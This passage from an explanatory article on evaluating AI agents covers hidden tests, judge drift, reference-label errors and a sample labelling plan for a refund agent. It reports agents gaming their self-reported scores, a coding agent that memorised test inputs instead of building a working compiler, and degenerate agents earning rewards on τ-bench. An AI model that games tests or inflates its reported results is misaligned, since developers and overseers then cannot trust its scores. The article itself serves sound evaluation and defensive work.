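where C is the number of ways to choose j − 1 rounds out of T − 1, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 5,000 cases and 50 rounds, it grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 cases and 40 rounds, it would be about 29 points at the fifth improvement, even with δ = 0.01. A small team should still hide exact scores, but it can't rely on the bound to vouch for the result.

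In ordinary use, the agents' strategies were simple enough that a fresh agent could largely reproduce their results from a 32-token description, which may explain why reusing validation data often does little damage. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, it was over 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short description.

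Validation and test scores also favour different entries on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025), cited in *AIRA_2* (2026), choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the final entry. The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better validation could recover, because the test score both chose the entry and decided the medal.

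### Hidden tests that ask for more

A fresh set of similar cases removes the winner's curse, but it won't reveal a weakness that all the cases miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check combinations of them, all of which the written specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test would run a query that needs all three.

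Every leading agent reached near-perfect visible scores, but hidden scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores averaged 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. Gaps were larger for weaker models and longer programs. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

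Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it clearly is, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an honest agent that built each part correctly and connected the parts badly would also show a gap. The developer's remedy is the same in both cases, because additional visible tests of single features would have exposed neither problem. The study used no LLM judge, so the result also shows that scoring outputs by running code instead of using a judge doesn't make a narrow target safe.

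*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool-using agents. It holds back 30% to 60% of its tests, including reworded requests and boundary cases such as an order worth exactly the refund limit. In production, a hidden test that the agent fails becomes visible and is used to repair the agent. This is sensible, but the test is then no longer an independent check, so someone has to write a new hidden test to replace it.

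### Before, during or after the search

Labels collected before the search can show which judge to use and where its rubric is wrong. But they cover only the old agent's outputs, and the judge may be more lenient towards the agents the search produces.

Checkpoint labels show whether the true outcome is still improving. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the visible scores were nearly saturated, so they couldn't show when to stop. More search never closed the gap between visible and hidden results, and for Codex and Claude Code the typical gap grew in the later steps, so an early check would have been too optimistic. A hidden check that can restore an earlier version, like Guo and colleagues', needs to reveal only whether to continue or go back.

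Labels on the current agent's outputs can also be used to retrain the judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this helps on mathematics problems. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers either from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems or from newer ones that solved 42–50%. They compared the two for each combination of three base models and three training methods, making nine comparisons.

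All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer answers instead improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. A judge therefore tends to work best on the kind of output it was trained on. Newer answers may also be harder to judge, but that can't fully explain the results, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones.

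Retraining can start from the old judge. Singh and colleagues tested this with only one method. For two of the three base models, the old judge trained further on new answers scored within a point of a judge trained only on new answers. For the third, it scored 3.3 points lower.

New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on problems they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. A refund team with few labels might therefore gain more by covering new kinds of request than by labelling more runs on familiar ones. The study used single answers from models that had not been optimised against the judges. Training an agent to score well with its judge could make the judge lose accuracy faster.

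A few dozen labels are too few to train a judge's weights in this way, but they can show which failures the judge accepts, and that may be enough to correct its rubric.

### Errors in the reference

All these methods correct the judge's scores towards the reference check, so they also reproduce the check's mistakes. Suppose the check passes 95% of correct refunds and 10% of incorrect ones. A perfect agent would then score 95%, and a true improvement of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.5. Collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

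Li cites several studies that found noise in SWE-bench's tests, and another showing that degenerate agents can collect rewards on τ-bench. A refund check could have the same weakness. If policy forbids a refund in 30% of requests, an agent that never changes the database gets at least 30% of the final databases right. The developer should run such an agent once to measure its score.

Tests can also be too weak, as some of Gabor and colleagues' hidden tests were. Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program that passes every test in *SpecBench*, which proves that the tests can all be passed together but not that they catch every wrong program.

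A judge can help find faulty reference labels, because a label is more likely to be wrong where the judge disagrees with it. Suppose the reference is wrong on 5% of runs and the judge on 20%, independently. They disagree on 23% of runs, and rechecking only those would find four-fifths of the reference's errors. In practice the two may share some mistakes, for example when a model supplied the labels, as one did for most of the code directories in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. The developer should therefore also recheck a few runs on which they agree, since correcting only the disagreements would bias the reference towards the judge.

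### An illustrative plan for 200 labels

Suppose the refund team plans forty rounds of prompt search and can pay an expert to write the correct final database for each of 200 requests. Code can then compare any version's results with those databases with almost no extra work. The numbers below are illustrative and untested.

| When | Requests | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50 | Choose the judge and fix its rubric |
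| After rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 40 | Continue or roll back |
| After a failed checkpoint | 30 | Revise the judge on the current agent's runs |
| After the search | 80 | Compare the final agent with the original |

The team assigns requests to the four groups at random, so that each group contains a similar mix.

The first 50 requests can rule out a bad judge but are too few to measure a good one precisely. If the original agent fails on 20 of them and the judge passes six of those failures, the judge's false acceptance rate could be from about 15% to 52%. The team should also run a few deliberately different prompts on these requests, including the one that always confirms a refund, to see whether the judge ranks them correctly. If the team plans to use best-of-n selection, it needs several attempts at each request, as Landesberg's recovery measure requires.

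At each checkpoint, code compares the current prompt with the original on the same 40 requests and gives the optimiser only a decision on whether to continue. Suppose the rule is to roll back after a net loss of six or more requests, and the two prompts usually differ in outcome on a quarter of them. The check would catch a fall of 20 percentage points about 80% of the time but a fall of 10 points only about 30% of the time, so it could detect a collapse but would usually miss a slow decline. If the two prompts were equally good, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time.

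After a failed checkpoint, the team runs the current agent on the reserve of 30, reads the failures that the judge accepted, revises the rubric, and searches again from the last good prompt. If no checkpoint fails, the team adds the reserve to the final test, as long as it set that rule before seeing any final results.

The team does not use the final 80 labels until it has chosen one prompt. If outcomes differ on a quarter of requests, the 95% interval for the improvement is about ±11 points, or ±9 with the reserve added. That is narrow enough to confirm a large gain, such as the 25 points from the retry instruction, but not a gain of five points. A team that expects only small gains should skip the reserve, run fewer checkpoints and put most of its labels into this final test.

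The plan changes if an expert has to judge every run separately, because the final comparison then uses two labels per request. Comparing the agents on 70 requests would take 140 of the 200 labels, leaving 60 for choosing the judge and a single checkpoint. Under either plan, once the team uses the final results to decide what to change next, those requests become development data and the next release needs new requests.
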